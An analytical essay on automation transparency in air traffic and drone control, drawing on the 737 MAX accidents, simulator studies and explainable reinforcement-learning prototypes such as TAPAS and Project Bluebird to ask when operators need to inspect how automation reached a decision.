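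The confusion began before MCAS activated. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, reconstructs the Lion Air flight using KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning that the aircraft was about to stall. Further alerts then indicated that the left and right instruments were showing different airspeeds and altitudes. The same faulty angle-of-attack value caused all of these warnings, but to the crew they looked like separate problems, and the crew had to work out for themselves which side was right.

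An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors could have pointed to the cause. But this alert had problems on the MAX, and KNKT recommended that Boeing and the American regulator ensure that delivered aircraft have their intended functions, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

When the crew retracted the flaps, they unknowingly armed MCAS. On the 737, pulling back on the control column normally stops the automation from moving the stabiliser to push the nose down, but it does not stop MCAS. Whether pulling back worked therefore depended on which system was moving the stabiliser, and the crew could not see that. Boeing had left MCAS out of both the crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the MAX.

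The captain used a switch on the control column to counter MCAS, which activated 21 times before he handed control to the first officer. He did not mention what he had been doing. The first officer did not correct the nose-down movements enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

Earlier in the flight, the crew had briefly extended the flaps again, which disarmed MCAS. Barshi and colleagues think the aircraft could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out, but nothing showed the crew how the flaps were related to the movements of the nose.

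In *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe describe the accidents as a catastrophic failure of transparency. In their 2020 report, Skraaning and colleagues explain that "transparency" can mean either that people see into the automation or the opposite, that it works so smoothly they don't notice it. Boeing designed MCAS to go unnoticed. The company had considered a light to warn pilots of an MCAS failure, but later combined it with the failure indicator for a related system.

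The accidents don't prove that a better display would have saved the aircraft. The Ethiopian crew supposedly knew about MCAS and had reviewed the procedure for disabling it. Their crash suggests that information alone may not be enough, although knowing that a system exists is different from seeing that it is acting on a bad value. Barshi and colleagues argue that fear and the constant shaking and noise of the stall warning would have made it harder for the Lion Air crew to reason through the problem. KNKT identified nine contributing factors, and AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) lists poor maintenance and the crew's performance among the problems.

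Boeing responded mainly by changing the automation. It said that MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a faulty value, and would never push the nose down so far that pilots could not override it with the control column. Pilots would also receive more information and training. If the automation compares its sensors, the crew no longer has to find this error in the seconds after take-off.

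It is sometimes reasonable to hide automation completely. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control in cars, which silently corrects a loss of grip and saves thousands of lives a year. They also wonder whether MCAS might have been safe in the background if it had used several sensors. Access to the lower levels is most valuable where the automation can't reliably check its own inputs and the operator has some independent evidence, such as the radar screen the Delft participants had.

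### From catching a fault to judging competence

To judge whether the automation is competent, rather than just catch a fault, the operator must estimate how well it will perform in all the situations where it is likely to be used. The operator can inspect only some of those situations.

If a controller inspects how the automation calculated 20 congestion limits and finds no errors, as many as 14% of all the limits could still be wrong, even if the 20 are a random sample and the controller never misses an error. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence range, because a system with that error rate has about a one in 20 chance of producing 20 correct limits in a row. If the controller notices only half of the errors, the figure rises to 28%. Even a controller who catches every error would need to inspect about 300 limits and find none wrong to bring the figure below 1%. In practice, the sample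 would not be random. A controller who inspects limits on 20 calm mornings learns little about how well the automation calculates them on a windy evening when half the drones are crowded around one hub.

A defender of downward transitions can reply that a derivation contains more information than a result. If the automation uses the same formula every day, a controller needs to see only once that the formula assumes evenly spread drones. The controller then knows that the formula will underestimate conflicts around a busy hub, even if it has not done so yet, and could not have learned this from twenty correct limits.

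An operator who sees the derivation can also notice when the automation has reached a correct result by mistake. Suppose the drones in the constructed district need to stay 100 m apart and fly at 15 m/s, so the correct limit is 21. If the automation uses a distance of 50 m and a speed of 30 m/s, the errors cancel out and it still suggests 21. Anyone who checks only the limit will find nothing wrong. But if a technician later corrects only the speed, the suggested limit will rise to 30, which would cause twice the tolerated number of conflicts.

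This reply seems right for automation that follows the same known steps each time, as the gas model does. It is weaker when the steps vary from case to case, or when the operator doesn't know enough to notice what the steps leave out.

An operator who finds a fault can also wrongly conclude that the automation is bad at its task. In the Delft experiment, the advice was bad because the data were bad. Finding the lagging position report showed a participant that one aircraft's reports were unreliable, not that the automation was bad at resolving conflicts. The sensible response was to reject advice that depended on that aircraft's reports and keep accepting the rest. But Bijsterbosch observed that some participants who met faults in the early runs became reluctant to accept correct advice later. A display could help by showing which other advice depends on the same faulty report.

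Operators can also make the opposite mistake and trust the automation more because it shows its workings. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which concerns autonomous ships, discusses a study whose participants considered the variables and weightings behind a recommendation to be critical to their trust. But the review concludes that transparency does not always make trust match the system's reliability. A list of variables and weightings can look just as convincing when one of the values is wrong.

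Written explanations carry a similar risk. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examines explanations generated by a language model and assumes that a fluent but wrong one would mislead an operator. This is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not test it with operators, and suggest that even a study with about ten people would help.

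The Delft results don't show that the links raised trust. In simple traffic, people with the links generally agreed less with the advice, whether or not there was a fault. They may have been checking more carefully, or they may have been more suspicious of all advice. An operator who rejects all advice will catch every fault, so an experiment also has to measure responses to correct advice. Borst and colleagues did this, and both groups accepted most of the correct advice. That makes general suspicion a less likely explanation, although eight people per group is too few to rule it out.

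The Delft detection rates also may not fully carry over to daily work. Six of the 16 pieces of advice were wrong, and participants knew that errors might occur. A control room would not keep using automation that failed this often. When faults are much rarer, operators may check less carefully or not at all.

Operators have to judge the automation's competence in general, because supervisory control exists for work in which nobody can check every decision. A controller who lets the automation postpone or reroute 18 flights an hour without inspecting each one is already judging how it handles cases the controller hasn't seen. Leaving that judgement to the designers and regulators who test the whole system is fair when the operator is only deciding whether to accept a single limit, and one correct derivation may then be enough.

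The controller can at least choose informative cases to inspect, such as days when the traffic barely fits the model's assumptions. The display could also calculate what the automation would do in a situation that has not arisen, which the controllers in the 2025 study wanted to know about their digital assistant. An operator could use these hypothetical cases to look for weaknesses before they appear in real traffic, provided the automation would behave as the display predicts.

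The Delft participants rated only the advice they had just received. To test whether seeing the lower levels helps people judge the automation's competence, researchers could let them inspect several derivations and then ask them to predict in which new situations the automation will fail.

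## Finding when operators must look down, and what it costs them

Showing the derivation of every limit and the reason for every refused flight would take more of a controller's attention than the traffic does. A designer therefore has to determine which decisions require the controller to look at the lower levels, and whether there is time to do so. The Score helps designers find those decisions because it shows each decision alongside the information the operator had at that moment.

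### From an episode to display requirements

Lundberg and Johansson suggest analysing an episode in three passes, which the analyst can repeat as they come to understand it better. The procedure below follows these passes and adds a final step that turns the result into display requirements.

1. Map the processes. List what the operator and the automation are controlling, who controls what, and which processes affect each other.
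2. Place the perception, decision and action points of one episode on the six levels, in order of time.
3. Mark the gaps. For each decision, write down what the operator needs to know and on which level it lies. There is a gap if the display lacks that information, or shows it without a link to the item in question.
4. Write one display requirement for each gap.

A control goes on the level of the thing it changes. If a lever sets how the automation balances two goals, its action point is on level 4. If the lever sets the speed of one drone, its action point is on level 1, even when the operator is moving it to balance the same two goals. The decision is still on level 4, and the distance between the decision and the action point shows how much the operator has to work out alone.

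Some gaps are harmless. Lundberg and Johansson analyse a landing clearance in a simulated control tower, where the controller reads an aircraft's position off the radar, checks the wind and looks along the runway. This information is on level 1, while the decisions go up to level 6, where the controller recognises a situation in which the aircraft can land. Tower controllers can cross these gaps many times a day because they have trained for it. The third step should therefore include judging whether a trained operator can cross the gap unaided in the time available.

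Lundberg and Johansson have not measured how difficult or slow their method is compared with others. They expect analysts to need software for long episodes or episodes with many simultaneous processes.

### A controller who doubts the limit

Suppose the automation suggests a limit of 30 drones for the constructed district. The controller has noticed drones jumping about on the map all morning and doubts the figure. The relevant processes are the traffic, the calculation of the limit, the approval of flights, and the ageing of the positioning equipment. The error lies in the equipment, which is easy to leave out because it changes over months.

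The table shows the controller's decisions in order, with invented times.

| Time | Decision | Level | Information needed | Display requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | Is a limit of 30 believable? | 4 | The inputs (levels 1 to 3) | List the inputs beside the limit, with their values, sources and ages |
| 20 s | Is the separation distance of 50 m still right? | 2 | Current position errors (level 1) | Show recent position errors next to those in the equipment test |
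| 45 s | Does the traffic fit the model? | 3 | Where the drones are (level 1) | Outline areas on the map that are more crowded than the model assumes |
| 65 s | What should the limit be if the distance is 100 m? | 4 | The effect of the distance (level 2) on the limit | Recalculate the limit when the controller changes an input |
| 80 s | Which flights would a limit of 21 hold back? | 4 | The automation's plan (levels 1 to 3) | Preview the plan before the controller confirms the limit |

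After 90 seconds the controller sets the slider to 21. The recalculation at 65 seconds is an upward transition, and a designer who thought only about downward transitions might have left it out. Without it, the controller would know that the distance was wrong but would have to guess a new limit.

To show position errors, the system also needs a second source of positions, such as radar. Discovering this on paper takes less work than discovering it after building the screen.

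Researchers can also derive tests from the requirements. To test the first two, they could plant an outdated separation distance and see whether controllers find it within a minute. If controllers don't, the display doesn't meet those requirements, however much information it contains.

A single episode reveals only its own requirements. For example, a controller who wondered why the limit had dropped overnight would need to compare two derivations, and nothing in the table lets them do that. Lundberg and Johansson doubt that a system can always give people the right information at the right time, because its designers would have to anticipate every event. The list of requirements is therefore a minimum, and the controller still needs a way to reach information that no episode called for.

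### Inspection time and time left

A drone flying at 15 m/s covers 1,350 m in the 90 seconds the controller spends inspecting the limit, but the limit itself acts slowly. With 30 drones in the air on half-hour flights, about one lands every minute. Even if the automation stopped all take-offs immediately, the number of drones would take about nine minutes to fall to 21. Starting that process 90 seconds later adds less than one conflict on average, by the formula behind the limit.

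Decisions about single drones are different. A designer can estimate how long the controller has to inspect one:

time for inspection = time left − time to decide and act − time for the action to take effect − reserve

A drone 900 m from a hospital's landing pad is 60 seconds away. Suppose the controller needs 10 seconds to decide and enter an instruction, the drone needs 15 to carry it out, and the designer wants 10 in reserve. That leaves 25 seconds, perhaps enough to check one input. Two drones flying straight at each other from 900 m apart would meet in 30 seconds, five fewer than the 35 needed for the decision, the response and the reserve. The controller couldn't usefully inspect anything, and a button that opens an explanation would be a distraction.

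Inspections that are quick enough for one decision may also take too much time when repeated. Inspecting four suggested limits an hour, at 90 seconds each, would take six minutes, or a tenth of the controller's time. Inspecting sixty flight approvals an hour, at 20 seconds each, would take a third of it.

### Asking the controller at a suitable moment

Automation that prompts the operator with a question can at least do so at a good time. *Reduced autonomy workspace (RAW)* (Nylin, Johansson Westberg and Lundberg, 2022) presents a design approach based on this idea for highly autonomous systems that sometimes reach the limit of what they can or may do alone.

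They illustrate it with two airliners, SAS123 and KLM456, whose routes cross at the same altitude. Without a change, the aircraft would pass less than 5 nautical miles apart. The most efficient solution is to turn SAS123 slightly to the right, but this would take it closer to the neighbouring sector than the rules normally allow. A left turn is safe but longer. The approach has four phases:

1. The automation identifies the need for help. Here, the right turn requires an exception that the automation has no authority to arrange.
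2. It evaluates whether to ask the controller and, if so, when and how.
3. The controller perceives the question and responds, in this case after calling the neighbouring sector.
4. The automation implements a solution. If the controller agrees to the exception it turns SAS123 right, and if the controller refuses or doesn't answer it turns the aircraft left.

When the automation asks the controller depends on three moments. The first is the horizon, before which it should not ask because the conflict might resolve itself or the weather might change. The second is the last moment at which the controller would still have enough time to think about the question. Nylin and colleagues want this thinking time to be fixed, so that controllers know how long they have. The third is when SAS123 must start its turn. Between the first and second moments, the automation waits to ask until the controller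 is less busy. If the controller stays busy throughout, the automation turns SAS123 left without asking.

The level of the question doesn't vary. The preferred question is on level 5. The automation asks to let SAS123 fly 1.7 nautical miles closer to the neighbouring sector than the rule allows. It explains that this would solve a conflict optimally and that there is no conflicting traffic in that sector. The controller can immediately weigh the rule against the efficiency gain. If the automation asked on level 3 whether it may turn SAS123 right by a certain number of degrees, the controller would have to study the radar to find out the reason for the turn and its consequences.

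Nylin and colleagues argue that designers should choose this level in advance because a controller's work stays on much the same level from hour to hour, whereas workload changes by the minute. A controller who always receives questions in the same form knows what to expect. This seems sensible if the designer chooses the right level. But a controller steering one aircraft around a thunderstorm may be working on level 1 for several minutes, and a question about goals would then interrupt that work.

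No controllers have tested the approach. Nylin and colleagues scripted the aircraft in a simulator and analysed the episode with the Score. They assume that the automation can detect how busy the controller is, perhaps from eye tracking. They intend the approach only for non-critical situations, where a missed question would reduce efficiency but not safety.

### Views that the operator opens

Nylin and colleagues say that controllers should not need to understand in detail how the automation works if designers follow the paper's principles properly. They compare this with trusting a competent colleague to ask for help when necessary. Controllers could still look at the radar, but they should not have to do so to answer the question.

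This works only when the automation detects that it needs help. In the constructed district, it has a separation distance, a formula and a tolerated conflict rate, so it calculates 30 without difficulty and nothing triggers the first phase. The controller will discover that the distance is outdated only by opening the derivation.

The statement that the neighbouring sector has no conflicting traffic has a similar weakness. If it is true, the controller doesn't need to look at the lower levels, but it could rest on a radar feed that stopped a minute ago. Linking the statement to the traffic picture and the time of its last update would let the controller check it without making every question longer.

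Views on demand have the opposite problem, because the operator has to suspect that something is wrong before opening them. A designer can combine the two by sending questions at a fixed level and giving each one the same route to the lower levels. Nylin and colleagues want questions to be predictable, and predictable views would help too. If the inputs always appear in the same place and order, the controller spends less of a 25-second inspection finding them.

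It may be worth letting the level vary more than the Reduced Autonomy Workspace does. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts* bases the design of displays for cockpits, control towers and airports on the psychological theory that people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. Its design method covers what information to show, when, for how long and at what level of detail. If the theory holds for controllers, a display might explain tomorrow's congestion in terms of goals and a drone two minutes away in terms of positions, though varying the level this way would make the display less predictable.

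There is little experimental evidence that choice by itself makes people more accurate. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), participants had to choose the best uninhabited vehicle for each of a series of missions, agreeing or disagreeing with advice from an automated aid. Higher transparency made them more accurate, but information about the automation's confidence in its advice did not.

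In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) examined whether people would do better if they chose the level of transparency themselves. They found that letting people choose did not improve accuracy compared with a fixed setting, though they had some reason to expect an improvement, since people might value information more when they had asked for it.

The same study examined whether people select more transparency when a decision is risky or seems difficult. Both are reasonable grounds for opening a view, but neither reliably indicates a hidden error. For example, a limit of 30 based on an old separation distance looks like an easy decision. This may partly explain why letting people choose didn't help, although other explanations are possible, such as the effort of choosing.

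*Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019) reports a similar result. Participants watched and listened for targets with the help of automation, and those given a preassigned level of automation performed better than those who could choose among four levels. The experiment concerned how much the automation did, not how much it showed, so it is only a parallel.

Neither experiment rules out views on demand. A designer may still want them to save space or to keep detail out of the way during busy periods, even if they don't improve accuracy. But a designer who knows that a particular input is often out of date should show its age on the main display so that the controller doesn't have to look for it.

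### What transparency does to workload

Reviews of transparency are mostly favourable. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) summarise two of them, by van de Merwe and colleagues and by Bhaskara and colleagues, as concluding that transparency generally helps people and automation work together. They also cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed. People also had better situation awareness (their grasp of what was going on around them) and depended more on the automation.

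*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much less favourable conclusion. The study tested 24 qualified US Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. They did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, setting radio frequencies from spoken instructions, keeping a moving circle on a target with a joystick, and balancing fuel between tanks. Automation could take over any of these tasks and did most of them at about 80% of a perfect score.

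In the transparent version, an extra panel showed the aviator's estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would take over a task or hand it back. The panel also let the aviator adjust some of the automation's settings. In the opaque version, the aviator saw only the switches for each task. The researchers also varied whether the automation suggested a change or imposed it. Every aviator worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations.

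Vogl and colleagues combined ten measures of workload and report that workload was higher with the panel (p = .002, η² = .35). The effect was large, with the display accounting for about 35% of the relevant variation. They also report that aviators without the panel understood the situation better and were better at projecting what would happen next. They recommend opaque displays for demanding operations, with transparency on demand or in training and rehearsal.

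The averages in the researchers' own report don't fit this account very well. The table combines the suggested and imposed changes. The researchers had reversed the signs of two scores so that higher would mean more workload, and the table restores the original signs.

| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel | Reliable difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
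| Warning-light score (higher is better) | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes |
| Comprehension (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Projection (higher is better) | 0.29 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Workload questionnaire after each block, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |
| Workload rating during the task, out of 10 | 5.2 | 5.3 | No |

The two displays reliably differed on only two individual workload measures, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score. In the printed results, both were better with the panel, and projection was much better. Only comprehension was worse with the panel. The aviators rated their workload almost the same with either display.

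Either the printed averages or their interpretation must be wrong. The interpretation may have overlooked the reversed signs, but the study's report doesn't contain enough information to tell. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence that transparency raises workload. The p-value doesn't help because it shows only that workload differed between the displays, not in which direction.

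The result about suggested and imposed changes is more consistent. Aviators who decided whether to accept a change scored an average of 0.84 on comprehension, against 0.64 for those who had the change imposed by the automation. This supports asking operators before making a change, as the Reduced Autonomy Workspace does. However, one of the comprehension questions was which tasks had recently been automated, and people are likely to remember changes they chose themselves.

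Automation may not be able to detect reliably when a controller is busy. Vogl and colleagues also describe physiological measurements of workload as noisy, and say that they vary with the person and the context. They avoided the problem by estimating workload from the known demands of the simulated tasks. In air traffic control, those demands aren't known in advance, so automation that waits for a quiet moment may often choose a bad one.

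### Why the results conflict

Researchers use "transparency" for different kinds of information, so the Army study would contradict the reviews less directly than it seems to, even if it had clearly found higher workload. Pharmer and colleagues list the raw data behind the automation's advice, its confidence in its own accuracy, and instructions about its algorithms. The Army panel instead showed why the automation was about to take over a task. An aviator who knows the workload threshold still does not know whether the fuel tanks are balanced. An operator who opens the derivation of a congestion limit learns about the decision itself, and that information is more likely to be worth the effort of reading.

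How much looking down disrupts operators also depends on their other work. The Army aviators had four tasks to do at once, and each glance at the panel took their eyes off those tasks. Someone choosing vehicles for missions is already looking at the advice and can read the reasons as part of the same decision. A traffic controller may be in either position, depending on how busy the shift is.

The choice of outcome also matters, because a person can become more accurate just by agreeing with the automation more often. Suppose the advice is right 80% of the time and someone accepts 70% of it at random. They will make the right decision 62% of the time. If a more detailed display leads them to accept 90%, still at random, that figure rises to 74%, but they also accept 90% of the wrong advice, up from 70%. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that transparency can bias people towards agreeing,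 and the meta-analysis found greater dependence on automation. An improvement in overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that people are checking the advice. To show that, researchers have to report results for wrong advice separately, as the Delft experiment did.

These differences make it unlikely that transparency has a single effect on workload. A designer would do better to measure how much workload a particular view adds during the busiest part of the job it is meant for.

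### How far ahead to show a plan

Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, asked expert controllers what they would find acceptable. Their design for a digital assistant limits the automation to supporting roles. The display shows the automation's state, the actions it proposes and who is responsible for each task, with short reasons the controller can act on. The researchers then used structured workshops to derive constraints on what controllers would delegate, when control should change hands, how far ahead the display should preview the automation's actions, and how selective the explanations should be.

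The preview horizon, or how far ahead to look, involves a trade-off in drone traffic too. In the constructed district, the controller needs 90 seconds to inspect a limit, and reducing traffic from 30 drones to 21 takes at least another nine minutes, so a preview of less than about ten and a half minutes would show the problem too late to prevent it. If the preview extended beyond half an hour, it would mostly concern drones that haven't taken off, and the plan would probably change before they did.

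The same shortage of time is a reason to explain selectively. If the limit has dropped because of the separation distance, the display can show the distance first and put the unchanged speed and conflict rate one level down. But because the automation selects which reasons to show first, an error in an unchanged input could stay hidden. The outdated distance was an unchanged input for 14 months. A selective display should therefore also show prominently any inputs that haven't been checked for a long time.

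Workshops like these can help designers avoid building displays that controllers would refuse to use, but they can't show that controllers will catch more errors with the displays they accept.

### When inspection has to happen earlier or later

Inspection before action is impractical when the time formula gives a negative result, when decisions are so frequent that checking them would leave too little time for the rest of the job, or when the operator is already overloaded, even if a rested colleague would have had time. In these cases, inspection has to happen during planning or in a review afterwards.

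| Decision | Time left | When to inspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept a limit for the next hour | Several minutes | Before accepting it |
| Postpone or reroute a batch of flights | A few minutes for the whole batch | The rule beforehand, and some of the flights afterwards |
| Clear a path for an ambulance helicopter | A minute or two | A prepared plan beforehand, and its execution afterwards |
| Steer two drones apart | Seconds | The avoidance method beforehand, and recorded cases afterwards |

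During planning, operators can inspect how the automation would handle a situation before it arises. In the helicopter example, controllers could review a prepared plan during a quiet period, see which drones would move and where they would land, and correct it. During the emergency, they would only need to recognise the situation, choose the plan and check whether its preconditions held, for example that the drones' landing places were free. Checking the preconditions would take much less work than tracing the whole plan.

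Reviewing a decision afterwards requires a record of the data the automation had at the time. If the system recalculates an old limit with today's separation distance, the reviewer will see a correct derivation and miss the error. The record must also include questions that the automation withheld. Nylin and colleagues suggest that frequent missed responses would indicate a problem, and that data on how often and why the automation requests help could be used to measure the whole system's performance. If a reviewer found that the automation had chosen the longer route 40 times in a week because the controller was always busy, they would have reason to change the staffing or the rule.

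Reviewing a flight afterwards can't prevent an error on that flight, so review should be the main check only when a single error is tolerable. People can tolerate a parcel waiting 40 minutes for no good reason, but not a collision with a helicopter. If an error would be that serious, the controller has no time to look, and nobody can test the automation well enough in advance, the designer should give the automation less to decide or make the traffic slower and sparser. If two drones approach each other at half the speed from twice the distance, the controller has four times as long to look.

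## Automation whose inner steps do not match the operator's levels

Inspecting the steps behind a decision is useful only if a person can understand them. The formula behind the 30-drone limit calculates a conflict rate as an intermediate step, so a display can show that rate. Suppose the city replaces the formula with a neural network trained on several years of traffic and the limits that experienced controllers set. The network takes in the drones' positions, the weather and the date, performs thousands of multiplications and additions, and produces a limit of 21. None of the intermediate numbers has to be a conflict rate or a separation distance.

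A designer could still show a conflict rate at the level below the new limit, but a separate program would have to calculate it. An operator who made a downward transition would then see a reconstruction of how the limit might have been produced rather than its actual derivation.

A reconstruction can be useful, but the display should label it as an independent estimate, not as the basis of the limit. If the old formula gives 30 and the network gives 21, the operator has a reason to look more closely. If both give 21, the operator learns that the two methods agree, but not why the network produced 21.

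### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the decision. An unfaithful explanation can still be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing.

Suppose in the training data, drones crowded around one delivery hub every Friday and no other day, and controllers lowered the limit from 30 to 21 each time. Crowding and the day of the week predict the lower limit equally well, and the network happens to use the day. The developers fit a second program to the same data to explain the network, but it gives crowding as the reason for the lower limits.

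| Day | Hub | Network's limit | Limit the explanation implies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friday | Crowded | 21 | 21 |
| Tuesday | Not crowded | 30 | 30 |
| Tuesday | Crowded | 30 | 21 |
| Friday | Not crowded | 21 | 30 |

Only the first two combinations occur in the data, so the explanation fits every case. It is also easy to believe, because the operator can see the crowding on the map. On the first crowded Tuesday, the network suggests 30. An operator who thinks the network reacts to crowding will assume that 30 already allows for it. By the earlier calculation, 15 drones bunched around the hub could produce about 72 conflicts an hour by themselves.

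Changing one input at a time would expose the error. If a tester keeps the Friday traffic and changes the date to Tuesday, the limit rises to 30. If the tester keeps the date and spreads the drones out, the limit stays at 21. Developers can run these tests on a copy of the network before the network goes into service.

Such tests can also mislead. If wind and crowding are each enough to lower the limit, removing only one does not change the limit, and a careless tester might conclude that neither matters. Tests may also combine inputs in ways that never occur in real traffic, and the network's response to them may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

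### Explaining a learned controller afterwards

One common way to explain a network is a saliency map, which shows how sensitive its output is to each input. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) presents one for a network that steers a simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learned by trial and error from rewards and penalties. At each step it estimates the future reward for turning left, turning right or flying straight, and picks the action with the highest estimate. The saliency map shows how much that highest estimate would change if each input changed slightly.

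The coordinates of the no-fly zone mattered most as the aircraft passed the zone, and the target mattered most on the final approach. Mehmeti and colleagues take this to mean that the agent put safety first and then pursued its goal.

That is plausible, but the zone is always in the middle of the grid, so the network could instead have learned where to turn from the aircraft's own position. High saliency for the zone's coordinates shows how the estimate would change if the zone moved, which it never did. An input could also raise the estimates for all three actions equally, which would give it high saliency but no influence on the turn. A better test would be to move the zone and see whether the aircraft avoids the new position. The researchers call the saliency map a preliminary approach, and they did not try it with controllers.

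#### TAPAS

The European research project TAPAS built two larger prototypes and tried them with operational staff from ENAIRE, Spain's air navigation service. Valle, Lema and colleagues describe both in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*.

*Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings* (Kravaris and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype that plans traffic flow a day ahead. It detects hotspots, where demand exceeds a sector's capacity by more than 10%, and removes them mainly by holding flights on the ground. Each flight is a separate agent that adds between 0 and 10 minutes to its own delay at every ten-minute step of the simulated day. On one busy day with 6,773 flights, the system cut the number of hotspots from 92 to about five by delaying some 1,645 flights.

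This leaves no overall plan for an operator to inspect. In the researchers' example, flight IBE3340 was delayed by a total of 100 minutes through 23 separate additions. The system never made a single decision to delay it by 100 minutes, so there is no such decision to explain when an operator asks why.

TAPAS explained the small decisions with decision trees, which reach a result through a series of simple conditions. The researchers trained the trees to choose the same delays as the network. For each addition to a flight's delay, the display lists the conditions along the tree's path. In one example, a flight received an extra minute of delay, and the conditions included that it was in three hotspots and would spend 19 minutes in its first sector. The display can also show reasons from the tree for a different choice.

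Trees trained on single days made the same choice as the network in 89.5% to 97.6% of cases, which Kravaris and colleagues call remarkable fidelity. But a tree can make the same choices as the network for different reasons, as the crowded hub shows. *CDT* (2020), which concerns other imitation trees, warns that fidelity is not sufficient for reliable interpretation, and also examines whether trees trained in the same way are similar. If two trees match the network equally well but give different reasons, the operator has no grounds for preferring either.

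The percentages may also overstate how well the trees match the decisions. Fewer than a quarter of flights received a delay of five minutes or more, so the right answer at most steps was probably "no extra delay", and a tree could score well by getting those steps right. Even if a tree matches 95% of decisions, and its errors are independent, it has only about a 31% chance of matching all 23 additions to one flight's delay.

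The explanations could also be long. The trees were between 24 and 35 conditions deep, so a single ten-minute step might come with more than 20 reasons. *XDQN* (2023) applies a more powerful imitator to the same kind of traffic problem. That imitator is hard to read, so the researchers add a method for measuring how much each input contributes to its predictions, which would give the operator an explanation of the imitator rather than of the automation itself.

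The staff explored the detailed explanations while learning the system and used them much less once they were working with it. They returned to the details when a solution was complicated. For example, a flight outside the original hotspots might be delayed because delays to other flights had created a new hotspot. Staff who applied only some of the proposed delays found that the solution did not always work, which suggests that they needed to see how the delays depended on one another. According to Valle and colleagues, the staff preferred aggregated information but valued being able to trace a solution to individual flights.

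The other prototype resolves conflicts between aircraft. A learned system looks ten minutes ahead and proposes changes of heading, altitude or speed, or a direct route to a later point. The display shows which aircraft are in conflict, when they will be closest, how severe the conflict is, and whether an earlier manoeuvre caused it. It also ranks the possible instructions. The researchers did not build a separate explanation component for this prototype.

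Controllers said this was enough. They tended to accept a solution that resolved the conflict even if they would have chosen another. Most thought that more information would not necessarily have improved their understanding, given how little time they had. When the researchers made the system malfunction, the controller noticed and took over in every run, though Valle and colleagues note that the controllers were well trained.

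The conflict prototype avoids the problem of faithfulness by giving controllers facts they can check. A controller can compare a proposed turn with the radar picture without knowing how the network chose it. This check works for single instructions but is much harder for a plan that delays 1,645 flights. It can show that the proposed turn is safe, but not how the system will behave in other traffic.

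Accounts of the project differ on how much the explanations helped. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that funded TAPAS, reports that feedback from the flow-management trials helped confirm that explainability is key to trust. After both sets of trials, Valle and colleagues concluded that users need a system they can trust more than they need explanations, and that seeing a solution's impact beforehand seems more valuable than explanations. One of them, José Manuel Cordero, told CORDIS, the EU's research information service, that exhaustive explanations eventually become too complex to add anything. Because the trials relied on observation, questionnaires and discussion with a small number of staff, they can show what operators wanted to see but not whether the trees' reasons were true.

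#### Project Bluebird

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air navigation service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has trained a reinforcement-learning agent to recommend turns and altitude changes. The case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* gives the agent's size as about 8,320 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which is tiny by current standards. Someone could print out every parameter and still not know why the agent turned an aircraft left, because the parameters don't correspond to anything a controller works with.

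The case study lists several candidate explanation methods. The table shows what each one measures and a mistake an operator could make with it.

| Method | What it measures | Possible mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward components | How the agent's behaviour balances separation, keeping to the route and avoiding needless instructions | Treating a general tendency as the reason for one turn |
| Value estimate | How much future reward the agent expects | Taking a low estimate as a warning that aircraft will come too close |
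| Policy entropy | How evenly the agent spreads its probabilities over the possible actions | Assuming that a confident recommendation is correct |
| Changes to inputs | How the recommendation changes when the data about one aircraft change | Assuming that this aircraft is the only cause |

Changing inputs is the most promising method for an operator because it can support testable statements. In the case study's example, the agent turns aircraft A left because B is closing from the right, and would not have turned A if B had been 5 nautical miles further away. Developers can move B in a simulation and see whether the agent still turns A. The statement also uses controllers' terms, even though the network doesn't have to represent "closing from the right" anywhere.

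These methods may not reveal that the developers rewarded the wrong thing. An agent that gives too little weight to a rare danger will be wrong consistently, so an accurate account of its behaviour may look orderly.

The case study gives no results for any of the methods, and its trial in live airspace is hypothetical. It also states that the learning agent has passed an assessment based on NATS's training course for new controllers. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe that assessment in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, but they tested Hawk, which follows rules, and Falcon, which uses optimisation to search for good routes. The case study later includes the question of whether the learning agent should take the assessment, so the pass is probably part of the imagined scenario.

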